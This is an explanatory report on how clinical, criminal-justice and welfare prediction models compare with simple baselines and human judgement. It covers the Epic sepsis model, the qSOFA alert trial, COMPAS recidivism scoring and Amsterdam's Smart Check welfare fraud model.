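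### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It can kill quickly, so hospitals have tried to detect it early with automated alerts. Epic Systems, whose records software covers about half of US hospital beds, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Version 1 was itself a logistic regression. One problem was leakage, because its inputs included antibiotics. Outside researchers found it performed poorly. In an early test on admitted patients, it had a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%.

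The Epic sepsis model did worse in emergency departments. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and sepsis began within the next six hours in 550 of them. They report a PPV of 7.6% and a sensitivity of 14.7%. The sensitivity figure favors the model because it leaves out 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, but not within six hours of each other. Counting these patients as missed cases lowers sensitivity to 10%.

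Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated a baseline of random alerts, which had a sensitivity of 1.3%. Version 1 clearly did better, but no hospital uses random alerts. Doctors and nurses already look for sepsis themselves, and in half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Ostermayer and colleagues accept that showing a model adds value requires testing it against clinicians working without it.

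Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For each health system, they chose the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity.

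| Health system | AUROC | PPV | Threshold (0–100) | Share of sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 14 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 29 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 37 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 was much better than version 1, which had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and PPVs between 7% and 14% on the same patients. But the results varied a lot between hospitals. A threshold of 37 found 60% of the sepsis cases at Emory, but the threshold had to be 14 to find the same share at Michigan. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

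The last column shows a further weakness. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because these scores are unreliable. They therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour. If the model would have missed all of them, including them would lower its sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. A bedside score that needs only vital signs could have covered these patients, so a fair comparison with such a score would have to include them.

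The model also produces many alerts. It calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and for each high score followed by sepsis within four hours, 23 to 68 high scores were not followed by sepsis in that time. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

### What version 2 has been compared with

Wong and colleagues compared version 2 with version 1 and with the staff's recognition of sepsis. They took the earliest order for antibiotics, a bacterial culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs that the organs are short of oxygen) as the time the staff recognized sepsis. When they counted only the scores from before that order, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, its median lead over the staff was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours.

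This is better evidence than version 1 had, but it doesn't compare the model with unaided staff. Clinicians received the model's alerts throughout the study, so an alert could have prompted the order that counted as the staff's recognition of sepsis. The model would then get credit for being first even if the staff would have noticed the sepsis at the same time without it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on sepsis alerts for patient care.

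They did not run any bedside score on these patients. They write that version 2 outperforms SIRS, SOFA and qSOFA, but their evidence is a 2023 study by Schertz and colleagues, and AUROCs from different hospitals are not comparable when the same model can score 0.82 at one and 0.92 at another. The hospitals' records probably contained all the data needed for the comparison. Calculating NEWS or qSOFA would have taken little extra work, and either would have shown how much of the 0.82 to 0.92 comes from vital signs alone.

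The definition of sepsis also affects the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently for 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. There were 5,832 cases of sepsis under one standard definition and 2,366 under another. The AUROC was 0.89 under the first, 0.94 under the second and 0.85 under a third. A company could therefore make its model look several points better by choosing a favourable definition, or by comparing its result under one definition with a checklist's published result under another.

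Patients who were never very ill also raised the overall AUROC. About two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Under the first definition, the AUROC was 0.75 among those who were admitted. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first lactate test was ordered. The easy cases would probably raise a checklist's AUROC too, which is another reason to test it on the same patients.

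Hospitals have been slow to respond to the evidence about version 1. In August 2025, about four years after the first unfavourable outside test, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic.

### A sepsis alert built on three signs

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Saudi Arabia of a much simpler alert, based on the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA). qSOFA gives one point each for breathing at least 22 times a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. Hospital software alerted the nurse and doctor when a patient had at least two of these signs within 12 hours.

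The trial began with 45 wards in five hospitals. At first, the software calculated alerts on every ward but hid them from staff. Every two or three months, the alerts became visible on another randomly chosen group of wards, until all the wards had them. This design, called a stepped wedge, lets researchers compare wards with and without visible alerts at the same time, and each ward before and after the change. The analysis covered 60,055 patients between October 2019 and July 2021.

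The alerts changed what staff did. According to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, 14.4% of patients who triggered a visible alert received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those who triggered a hidden one. Lactate testing was also more common with visible alerts (14.2% versus 10.3%).

The effect on deaths is harder to interpret. Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on the other wards. After adjusting for differences between wards and time periods, the researchers estimated that the alerts reduced the risk of death by 15% (95% interval 7% to 23%). This would mean about one death avoided for every 206 patients screened.

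Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* objects that the benefit appears only after adjustment and is too small to justify changing hospital systems. The unadjusted comparison is unreliable, though, because most of the data from wards with visible alerts come from the later months of a stepped-wedge trial, which fell during the pandemic. On those wards, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% on the others, and more patients had weakened immune systems. Equal death rates despite sicker patients could well mean that the alerts helped.

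Slightly more patients died on the wards with visible alerts, a raw difference of 0.1 percentage points. Sensible Medicine also uses this difference to calculate that 1,000 patients would need screening to prevent one death, but the raw figures show no prevented deaths. Its other objections are stronger. One is that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died the next week counted as a survivor.

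The alerts may also have caused harm. After adjustment, the odds of an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest were 24% higher, those of starting dialysis 20% higher, and those of a *C. difficile* infection, which antibiotics can cause, 30% higher. Sensible Medicine attributes these results to overtreatment. But the adjustment may not have fully accounted for the sicker patients, in which case the results would exaggerate the harms and probably understate the benefit. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, which fits with earlier treatment.

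Even with these doubts, the trial provides randomised evidence on deaths, which Wong and colleagues' study of version 2 of the Epic model was not designed to do. The trial compared the qSOFA alert with usual care, so it can't show whether a more accurate AI alert would save more lives. A hospital could test that by using the same design to switch wards from a qSOFA alert to an AI one. Until then, a company selling a sepsis model should have to show more than an improvement over having no alerts, because a pop-up message based on three signs may achieve that too.

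### Language models as clinical predictors

Hospitals could also ask a general-purpose language model to estimate risk from a patient's record. They would not have to train a model, but early results were poor. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with boosted decision trees trained on each hospital's own records.

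| Prediction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge within 24 hours, Vanderbilt | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Intensive care within 24 hours, Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The figures are AUROCs, so GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing. Adding five past patients with known outcomes to the instructions raised GPT-4's results by only about 0.01. The Vanderbilt task was especially hard for a language model because many of the inputs came from logs of how staff had used the records software. The trees could learn from past patients what patterns in those logs meant, but GPT-4 had little basis for interpreting them. But the gap was even larger on the intensive care task, which used ordinary vital signs and past hospital visits.

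Newer language models do better. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 large language models, including GPT-5 and several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 11 conventional models. GPT-4o was the best language model at predicting deaths in hospital from tables of measurements, with an AUROC of 0.86, but a specialised neural network trained on the full dataset reached 0.94. With very little training data, the best conventional model reached only 0.80, below GPT-4o.

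This could be useful where data are scarce. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, give the example of rare diseases, where a hospital may have records for only a few tens of patients. But a model fitted to so few patients is a weak baseline. For general deterioration, the hospital could use NEWS, which needs no local training data. Language models also don't always have an advantage with small samples. On a second dataset, boosted trees with the same limited training data had an AUROC of 0.99, which left almost no room for improvement.

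Language models have a clearer advantage with doctors' and nurses' notes, which a points rule can't use. Zhu and colleagues gave language models notes from the first 24 hours of a stay and asked them to predict which patients would die in hospital. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.91 without training on the task, compared with 0.88 for the best of the older language models the researchers had trained for it. GPT-5 reached 0.90. All of these models are now old, and current ones may do better.

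Zhu and colleagues' highest figure, 0.98, needs more caution. It comes from identifying patients who died by reading their discharge summaries, which staff write at the end of the stay. A summary may record the death, so Zhu and colleagues call this task document classification rather than prediction. It could help a hospital code its old records, but it can't help a nurse decide whether to call a doctor, because the summary hasn't been written yet.

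## Bail and recidivism scoring

Many American courts consider a risk score when deciding on pretrial release, sentencing or parole. The best-known score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by equivant, formerly Northpointe. By 2018 courts had used it on more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

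After an arrest, staff ask the defendant 137 questions, such as whether a parent has ever been in jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. One COMPAS model predicts any new crime, and another predicts violent crime. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains that each model gives a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". COMPAS's developer keeps the formula secret.

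Police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in 2013, and he pleaded guilty to eluding an officer. The judge considered his high COMPAS score along with his criminal record and sentenced him to six years. Loomis appealed, arguing that nobody could examine the formula. According to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), the state's Supreme Court rejected the appeal because the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but it urged caution in using the score.

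In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Julia Dressel, a student at Dartmouth College, noticed that both sides assumed the software predicted better than people do, but she found no research proving it.

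### The Dartmouth experiment

Dressel and the computer scientist Hany Farid published their test in 2018 as *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's data and recruited 400 people online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, so 20 people judged each defendant. Each description gave seven facts: age, sex, the charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges.

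Participants predicted, yes or no, whether each defendant would commit a crime within two years, and learned immediately whether they were right. They earned $1, plus $5 if they got more than 65% right. Another group also saw the defendant's race.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predict that nobody reoffends | 52% |
| One participant, on average | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Majority vote of 20 participants | 67% |
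| Formula using age and prior convictions | 67% |

The majority vote and COMPAS agreed on 692 of the 1,000 defendants. The reported accuracies imply that they were right about 73% of the time when they agreed. On the 308 where they disagreed, the vote was right about 163 times and COMPAS about 145 times, both close to half.

Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reports that individual participants scored from 38% to 80% and takes this as a warning against relying on one person's judgement. But each participant judged only 50 cases. If all 400 participants had been equally good, luck alone would have spread their scores from roughly 41% to 83%.

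*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (Mallari, Tan and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got almost the same average accuracy. It also recalculated the original participants' error rates by race, using individual answers instead of majority votes.

| Participants who did not see race | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 62.2% | 63.2% |
| Wrongly expected to reoffend, among those who did not | 46.7% | 31.1% |
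| Wrongly expected not to reoffend, among those who did | 31.1% | 42.7% |

This is the pattern ProPublica had criticised in COMPAS, and it appeared although these participants did not know anyone's race. A difference in recorded reoffending between the groups is enough to produce it. If *b* is the share of a group that reoffends, the false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom a method flags) is:

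False positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Suppose that in two groups, 60% of the people a score flags as high-risk reoffend (its PPV), and the score flags 60% of those who reoffend (its sensitivity). If half of one group reoffends, its false positive rate is 40%. If 40% of the other group reoffends, its false positive rate is about 27%. Replacing COMPAS with a short formula would not remove this gap. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the two-input formula had almost the same racial disparities as COMPAS.

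The experiment bears on three separate claims: that COMPAS beats a short formula, that COMPAS beats people, and that any formula beats people. News reports often treated the experiment as a single contest between people and machines.

### COMPAS against a short formula

The two-input formula was a logistic regression on age and number of prior convictions. Adding the other five facts did not help. The seven-input version was correct for 66.6% of all 7,214 defendants, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. More complicated models did no better, and Farid told Route Fifty that the data might contain no further signal. A team led by Cynthia Rudin at Duke University had already matched COMPAS with a few rules based on age, sex and prior convictions.

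The company, equivant, disputed the description of its product in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It says that the risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the 137 questions measure "needs", which don't enter the score. This is believable because Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who say they have no ties to the company, also write in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that few of the changeable circumstances COMPAS asks about contribute to the risk score.

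Predicting only as well as a two-input model is less embarrassing for a model with six inputs than for one with 137. It is also less surprising, since overlapping inputs add little. But the correction doesn't give courts a reason to buy COMPAS for its predictions, because it means the product is itself a short formula with secret weights. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes people who received wrong scores because of errors in their criminal histories and had no way to correct them afterwards. Defendants can check their scores by hand if the formula is based on age and convictions.

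The questionnaire may still help probation officers, who use answers about work, drugs and family to plan supervision and treatment. Holsinger and colleagues cite studies in which people whose scores on other tools fell over time were less likely to be arrested again. The baseline for this use would be a shorter questionnaire about needs, which nobody tested here.

Equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their formula on the same data, which would exaggerate its accuracy. Any exaggeration would be small, because the formula has only two inputs and the data cover thousands of defendants. A later study fitted a logistic regression to 6,214 of the Broward defendants, using the facts shown to participants, and tested it on the other 1,000. The regression was correct for 68%, against 65% for COMPAS.

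A better reason for caution is that ProPublica included some people scored too recently for a full two-year follow-up, but only if they had reoffended. This made reoffending look more common than it was. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that correcting the mistake changes the PPV but hardly affects the share of reoffenders COMPAS misses. The short formulas may have gained a little from being fitted to the same flawed records, so their lead of two or three points may not be real. Even so, COMPAS has not been shown to outperform them.

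### COMPAS against people

The majority vote tied with COMPAS, but single participants did about three percentage points worse, a difference that Holsinger and colleagues point out was statistically significant. The single participant is the fairer comparison because a judge normally decides bail or a sentence alone.

Holsinger and colleagues also argue that the experiment made prediction too easy. Participants saw only facts that help predict crime, whereas judges read through many reports and statements, much of it irrelevant. Participants also received feedback after every answer and could learn from it, while judges rarely find out what happened to the people they release. Finally, the $5 bonus could have led some participants to look up the best predictors of crime online. That last objection is a weak defense of COMPAS, because if a quick web search is enough to match it, a court could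 give its judges the same information for free.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested the objections about feedback and information. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the bail checklist of age and missed court dates. The team collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people online, asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and randomly chose who would get feedback.

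| Outcome in Broward County | Share with the outcome | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| New arrest for violence | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Removing the feedback made little difference to predictions of any new arrest but a very large difference to predictions of violent crime. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told participants how rare violent crime was, but those without feedback still expected far too much of it. Participants with feedback gradually adjusted their predictions.

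COMPAS predicted violent crime clearly better than people did, but predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime is also right 89% of the time. COMPAS avoided the participants' overestimate of risk. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could ask judges to record their own estimates and then show them how those estimates turned out, which might correct this mistake without any software. They expect judges' ability to rank defendants by risk to be harder to improve.

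Scientific American reported that Dressel and Farid contested the new findings. The main dispute is about feedback, and Lin and colleagues have the stronger case because a courtroom provides almost none. But neither study tested judges, so neither compared COMPAS with the existing court process.

### Any formula against people

Lin and colleagues also gave some participants more information. They used two groups of offenders with scores from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), an older checklist that covers factors such as criminal history, employment and drug use. Some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests. Others saw age, sex and a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as a drinking problem that interfered with work.

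The fuller descriptions hardly helped people, but they helped the regression rank offenders. In a southwestern state, where 9% of people on probation went back to prison, the half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the regression. A half picked at random would be expected to contain 50%. In a midwestern state, the figures were 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression. The regression had an advantage over the LSI-R because the researchers fitted it to the local data.

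With the shorter descriptions, people ranked offenders about as well as the formulas did, so the formulas' lead came mostly from using the extra facts better. Those facts were all relevant and consistent, so the experiment tested the effect of more information, but not of the irrelevant or inconsistent details in a real case file. Lin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant details would make people do even worse. A real file may also contain an unusual fact that decides the outcome, like the broken leg in Meehl's example of the cinema trip.

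Bansak found another advantage for formulas in the original Dartmouth data. Bansak used the share of participants who predicted that a defendant would reoffend as the crowd's risk estimate, so 15 out of 20 meant a 75% risk. The average squared error of these estimates was 0.240, against about 0.21 for logistic regression. Giving every defendant a 50% risk would score 0.25, so the crowd did barely better than that by this measure. The crowd was overconfident because too many of its votes were near-unanimous.

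The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, because Dressel and Farid did not ask participants for probabilities and an evaluator could recalibrate the votes. But the crowd's AUROC, which doesn't depend on calibration, was also somewhat lower (0.71 against about 0.74). Boosted decision trees had only slightly lower squared error than logistic regression and no better AUROC.

Dressel and Farid's two-input formula is itself an algorithm, and it was more accurate than the average participant in their study. Their conclusion that the results cast significant doubt on the whole effort of predicting reoffending by algorithm therefore goes too far. The evidence for formulas in general fits with the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl counted, but it gives a court no reason to prefer COMPAS to a simple formula.

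### The outcomes of detained defendants

To compare a score with judges, a researcher needs to know what each defendant would do if released. This is missing from the records for people who stayed in jail, since they had no chance to miss a court date, a problem known as selective labels. It affects the Broward comparisons less because the follow-up excluded any initial time in jail, but a bail decision determines whether the defendant spends that time in jail.

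Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 (20%) miss court. A formula fitted to these outcomes will predict a 20% risk for all 100. If the judge jailed the other 40 roughly at random, about eight of them would have missed court if released. But if the judge jailed people who seemed agitated or evasive at the hearing, the number might have been 20. The data are compatible with any number from zero to 40, so the true rate for the whole group could be anything from 12% to 52%.

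*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge may set bail at an amount that one defendant can pay and another can't. Whether the researcher sees an outcome then depends on the defendant's savings as well as the judge's decision.

A common correction for missing outcomes gives more weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones. If defendants of a certain kind have a one-in-four chance of release, each one released counts as four. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this doesn't work for defendants who have no chance of release, such as those ineligible for bail, because there are no similar released defendants to weight. Researchers can also fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) argues that every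 method for doing so relies on unverifiable assumptions.

### Lenient and strict judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly addresses the lack of outcome data for jailed defendants by comparing bail judges in New York City, some of whom release many more defendants than others. If the judges receive similar cases, the lenient judges' releases show the outcomes of people whom the strict judges would have jailed.

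Here is an invented example in which lenient and strict judges each see 1,000 similar defendants.

| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judges | 800 | 112 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm jails 100 more | 800 | 90 |

The algorithm starts with the 900 people whom the lenient judges released, ranks them by predicted risk and "jails" the top 100, leaving 800 released. The researcher already knows which of the 900 missed court. If 45 of those 100 did, jailing them would have cut missed dates from 135 to 90. The strict judges also released 800 people, but 112 of them missed court. The algorithm would therefore have prevented 45 missed dates, compared with 23 for the strict judges and about 15 for jailing 100 of the 900 at random.

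The comparison assumes that the two sets of judges get similar defendants, so it would fail if the court sent the most serious cases to the strictest judges. The algorithm can also jail someone a lenient judge released, but it can't release someone that judge jailed, because there is no record of how that person would have behaved if released. In the example, the algorithm therefore keeps the lenient judges' first 100 detentions, including any good decisions based on what they saw in the courtroom.

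*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that strict judges did not concentrate on the riskiest defendants when they jailed more people. In the study's best-known results, which Manchanda and colleagues quote, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

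Those two figures depend on a stronger assumption than the comparison of lenient and strict judges does. In the simulations behind them, the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate what those people would have done. If judges had good reasons for jailing them that the records don't show, the estimates are too optimistic. The simulations also assume that courts would always follow the algorithm. Trials are needed to test whether judges who receive a score change their decisions.

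There is also disagreement about what judges are trying to achieve. A judge may jail someone with a low risk of missing court because a victim is in danger, and a test based on court attendance would count that as a mistake. *Man and machine* describes a later analysis of the same data in which the effect of replacing every decision depended on which policy preferences the researchers assumed.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, without using any outcome data. Judges would have done better by following this model than they did on their own, probably because it keeps a judge's general rule and leaves out the inconsistency, including overreactions to striking details. A court considering an AI score should therefore include such a model among its baselines.

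The algorithm was not compared with a short rule. Jung and colleagues found that a random forest with 64 inputs did almost no better than their bail checklist, although their data came from outside New York. A checklist using two or three facts might therefore have achieved much of the gain in New York.

Judges sometimes outperform formulas. *Man and machine* also covers a study of the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based score for pretrial decisions. Its recommendations had a higher error rate and more false positives than judges deciding alone, and following them would have meant imposing cash bail more often than necessary. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the New York results, because Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. Harsher recommendations will produce more false positives even if the score ranks people well. A court using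 the Public Safety Assessment might be able to fix the problem by raising the threshold.

### Rules in place of discretion

If judges would do better by following their own habits consistently, a court might consider turning those habits into a rule. This would be difficult because habits can differ from judge to judge. When Manchanda and colleagues fitted decision trees to the rulings of 21 magistrates in Harris County, each magistrate's tree was different.

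Age mattered for all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important inputs for 12 of them. This doesn't prove discrimination, but using race in a written rule would be a serious problem. The models of two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger, so the county would have to decide which magistrate's treatment of young defendants to adopt before writing a rule.

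The study has no data on what defendants did after release, so it can't show which magistrate's rule works best. Consistency alone doesn't make a rule good, since a magistrate who jailed everyone would be perfectly consistent. With good outcome data, the county could test all 21 trees as baselines, although selective labels would again be a problem.

Manchanda and colleagues say they want people to be able to step in when the data are wrong or a case is unusual, and that they don't want to replace judges with algorithms. In one pair of cases, the database recorded no difference between two family assault charges of the same legal grade, but the magistrate released only one defendant because the other's attack was much worse.

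Harris County already uses a simple rule for most misdemeanours. Under a 2019 settlement, defendants are released promptly without a bail hearing unless their case falls into one of several exceptions. Magistrates use their discretion only in those exceptions, and they must find "clear and convincing evidence" of danger or flight risk before requiring money bail. This division seems sensible because the rule covers routine cases, while the hearing gives magistrates time to consider facts that aren't in the database.

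### Rearrest as an outcome

COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but researchers can check it only against records of arrests and similar events. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* points out that many offenders never get caught. Some people who are arrested have done nothing wrong, and police treat groups differently. Dressel and Farid note that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences.

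Using rearrest to measure reoffending can distort a comparison between an AI system and a simple baseline. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, but police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are then 15% and 7.5%. A system that uses each defendant's address will predict rearrest better than a formula that uses only age and convictions. Its extra accuracy comes entirely from the difference in policing, and it will wrongly rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous as people in the second.

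The short formula can also reflect policing patterns, because convictions depend on policing too, but it has fewer inputs that could carry those patterns. A court should therefore be suspicious of an AI system that outperforms the formula only after adding inputs such as location.

Researchers can't easily measure how large this effect is. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* fitted simple and complex models to rearrests among 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. No one had observed actual offending, so the paper used simulated offending to test how well the models predicted it.

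Using several outcomes would help. Arrests for serious violence probably depend less on where police patrol than drug arrests do, but they are rarer, so an evaluation needs more data. For bail, missed court dates are a better measure because the court records them itself, but the record may not distinguish a defendant who fled from one who forgot the date or couldn't get time off work.

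## Welfare and benefit fraud detection

A welfare agency, unlike a bail court, can avoid the selective labels problem by investigating some randomly chosen claims. It can use the results to measure how much fraud and error a model misses and how much better the model is than random selection.

### Random audit samples

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 claims and a model flags 500 of them. Investigators check all 500 and find that 150 are incorrect, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 30%. To estimate how many incorrect claims the model missed, the agency investigates a random sample of 400 of the other 9,500 and finds that 20, or 5%, are incorrect. If that rate holds for all 9,500, the model missed about 475 incorrect claims. The total is then about 625, so the model's sensitivity is about 150/625, or 24%.

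With a sample of only 400, the true rate among the unflagged claims could plausibly be between 3% and 7%, which would put the model's sensitivity between about 18% and 34%.

The agency can use the same measure to compare ways of choosing 500 claims to investigate. The figures for the simple rule and the caseworkers are also invented.

| How the agency chooses 500 claims | Incorrect claims found | Hits per 100 investigations |
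|---|---|---|
| At random | 31 | 6 |
| Simple rule | 125 | 25 |
| Caseworkers | 140 | 28 |
| Model | 150 | 30 |

The model finds only two more incorrect claims per 100 investigations than the caseworkers do, although the agency could truthfully say that the model is nearly five times as effective as random selection.

Each year, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) audits random national samples of claims for five or six benefits and uses the results to estimate fraud and error across the system. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the benefits DWP sampled made up 91% of its benefit spending in 2025-26. DWP estimated that overpayments made up 8.5% of spending on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, down from 9.7% a year earlier. The audits also find underpayments, which a model trained only to find fraud would miss.

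Random audits put many people with correct claims through a check, and reviewers can still miss well-hidden fraud, such as undeclared cash wages. Estimates of missed fraud based on these audits are therefore probably too low.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a model that would outperform its caseworkers. Until 2007, the city visited the home of every welfare applicant, in effect flagging everyone. Later, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

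In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The city disclosed its code and ran tests for journalists, who published the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which is designed to let staff see how each input affects a score. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

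The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had marked more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas the caseworkers' process flagged only about 7% of people. Without a correction for this difference, the model's scores can be far too high for new applications. Suppose half the training cases are worth investigating, but only 7% of new applications are. An uncorrected score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. Among new applications, the odds are 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.10, which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least an even chance of being worth investigating, the city would have to raise the threshold to about 0.93.

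The training labels were also unreliable. The city admitted that its staff made subjective judgements about what was worth investigating, so the model could learn their mistakes.

### The trial on past applications

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a good way to find false alarms. Rechecking a random sample of the unflagged applications would also have let the city estimate how many cases the model missed.

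The first version was biased against applicants with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 26% | 44% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags | 40% | 33% |

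The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It also found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

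The city then measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way. The Pulitzer Center notes that this comparison is rare before deployment. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that keeping its caseworkers would avoid bias.

The data scientists tried to correct the model by changing how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among the other cases. This removed most of the nationality gap in the test data but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

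In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model is better than a staff member at judging which applications to investigate. The register now lists the model as out of use but still includes this claim.

Smart Check was apparently never compared with a points rule using the same 15 inputs. Amsterdam had previously used a points rule called the Fraud Scorecard, which scored applicants on crude factors including education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. The city could have built a better one from the Smart Check inputs. Because the model had only 3,400 training cases, a points rule might have done about as well.

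### The live pilot

The city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check failed at both of its main aims. Investigations mostly rose instead of falling, and the share of investigated applications that were worth investigating was almost the same as under the caseworkers' process.

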